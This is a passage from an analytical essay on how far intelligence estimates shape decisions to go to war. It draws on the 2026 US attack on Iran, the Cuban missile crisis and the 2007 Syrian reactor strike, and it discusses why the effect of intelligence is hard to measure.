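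A leader may also have several reasons for war, and intelligence may be relevant to only one of them. According to Defense News (2026), Trump said he wanted to see regime change in Iran, in addition to the nuclear and missile aims, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said regime change was not the purpose of the war. An estimate that the regime would survive is a strong argument against a war to overthrow it, but hardly any argument against one to destroy missiles.

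### What Washington had been told about Iran

About a week before the attack on Iran of 28 February 2026, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on what might follow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring in a new government, even if Iran's leaders were killed (Fortune, 2026).

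The CIA had also studied the question in the two weeks before the war. Banco (2026) reported in *Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced by IRCG* that the agency's analysts thought hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards would probably replace Ayatollah Khamenei if he died, though they were not certain of any outcome. US intelligence officials reportedly thought Israel's plans to topple the regime were "detached from reality," and CIA director John Ratcliffe called the idea "farcical."

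More warnings came to light in August. The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, warned Trump that killing Khamenei could bring a hardliner to power and lead to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) adds that she thought a more extreme government might pursue nuclear weapons faster. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance opposed the war.

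Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill, writing for RUSI, conclude that intelligence made the opening strikes possible but had little influence on the policy behind them. They think Trump followed his instincts and that the quick capture of Venezuela's president in January had made him too optimistic. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, also blames the president's decisions rather than the analysis. AI contributed to the military planning, where intelligence succeeded, by helping the US military plan a campaign against more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

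The case looks more like neglect than politicization. Betts (2025) recounts in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that Gabbard fired top managers of the National Intelligence Council in 2025 after it undercut the legal basis for one of Trump's deportation policies. Analysts then had good reason to expect trouble if they displeased the president again, but the council still produced an unwelcome report.

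Most of this comes from leaks by anonymous officials, who may have wanted to show that they had been right. The CIA's assessment became public on the first day of the war and the council's a week later, so hindsight can't explain all of it. The August accounts are weaker evidence because by then it was known how the war had gone. Officials may also have leaked selectively, and assessments that favored an attack may have stayed secret. According to The Times of Israel's *US intel assessment before war said assault on Iran unlikely to topple*, the White House would not say whether Trump had seen the council's report.

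Lomas and Savill also offer evidence that does not depend on leaks. If US leaders had expected Iran to attack the Gulf states, they would probably have sent more missile defenses there beforehand. If they had expected trouble in the Strait of Hormuz, they might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before Iran's larger warships. The United States apparently did neither, which suggests that its leaders did not take the warnings seriously. But missile interceptors were scarce and the Pentagon also needed them in Asia, so the failure to send more is only partial evidence.

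Going to war despite a discouraging intelligence estimate does not prove that the leader ignored it. Trump could have accepted that a hardliner would probably succeed Khamenei and still have thought the war worthwhile. The RUSI paper calls linking one piece of intelligence to one policy decision "often a futile gesture," but it also describes the news of Khamenei's location as decisive for the timing.

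### When intelligence did change a decision

Archives from the Cuban missile crisis show in more detail how a president used intelligence. On 21 October 1962, the day after choosing a blockade, President Kennedy asked his military advisers to review the case for an air strike again. According to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's notes, the United States had probably located no more than 60 percent of the missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor said a strike could destroy at most 90 percent of those. A strike would therefore have left almost half the missiles intact.

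Kennedy kept to the blockade. He had other reasons for it, so the figures probably did more to reinforce his decision than to cause it. They are still evidence against the claim that leaders disregard intelligence, but they don't support the optimistic view that better intelligence makes war less likely. If better software had found 95 percent of the missiles, Taylor could have offered to destroy about 86 percent of the total, and the case for bombing would have been much stronger.

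In 2007 Israel and the United States made different decisions about the same discovery. Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in eastern Syria that showed a nuclear reactor under construction, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American agencies agreed it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush cited this as a reason to refuse. Israel destroyed the reactor that September. Israel could hardly have attacked without knowing what the building was, so this is a strong example of intelligence leading to an attack.

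That December, US intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Bush later wrote that this tied his hands, because he could not have explained an attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons program. He did not say he would otherwise have attacked, and memoirs are not neutral evidence. But his explanation fits Rovner's point about persuasion, in that the estimate constrained him because the public could read it.

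Intelligence estimates have not constrained every president. In June 2025 Trump claimed that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. When reporters pointed out that Gabbard's analysis contradicted this, he replied, "I don't care what she said." Within days he bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The effect of an estimate evidently depends heavily on who receives it and how much political trouble it can cause.

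### Why the effect is hard to measure

Wars that intelligence prevents leave little evidence. Suppose that 10 of every 100 crises would lead to war without good intelligence, and that good intelligence prevents 3 of those wars. A historian who studies the 7 remaining wars will find that intelligence failed every time, although it reduced the number of wars by 30%. The 3 successes look like the 90 crises that would have ended peacefully anyway. Much of the skeptical case rests on famous failures, so it has this bias.

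Even a successful warning can discredit the analysts who give it. If they predict an attack and the attacker cancels it because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out false, as the historian Avi Shlaim pointed out in a passage that Betts quotes. Israel's preparations in May 1973 may have caused such a cancellation. Elazar's colleagues could not tell whether they had, and they trusted him less afterward.

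Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he told them they were wrong. He boasted that he had been mistaken only twice. He was right about 96 percent of the time, but his two errors were the world wars. Anyone who judges an AI system by how often its forecasts come true could likewise rate it highly even if it missed the major wars.

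Statistics are of limited help because there have been too few crises. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the risk of war from 10 to 7 percent, researchers would need about 1,350 crises with better intelligence and 1,350 without it. The main academic list has only about 500 since the First World War. Many disputes also never reach the list. A weaker state that knows its rival can see its forces clearly may make concessions before a crisis begins, and no record of conflict would then show that intelligence had changed the settlement.

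Better evidence could still prove the skeptics wrong. The most direct evidence would be dated records showing that a leader decided to attack and then called it off after a particular report, while nothing else important changed. A few such cases would show that intelligence can prevent wars, though not how often it does.

Satellite launches offer another test, since rockets often fail for technical reasons unrelated to politics. If states whose first reconnaissance satellites reached orbit then had fewer serious disputes than states whose launches failed, skeptics could not easily attribute the difference to wealth or nuclear weapons. There may be too few such launches for a firm answer.

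Experiments could test the role of judgment more quickly. Researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis and the same reasons for war, but vary how accurate their intelligence is and whether an AI system sets out the evidence against their plan. CSIS's crisis game could not test this because its players never had to decide whether to start a war. If accurate intelligence made officials much less willing to start a war, even when they had favored it at first, Betts's argument about closed minds would look considerably weaker.
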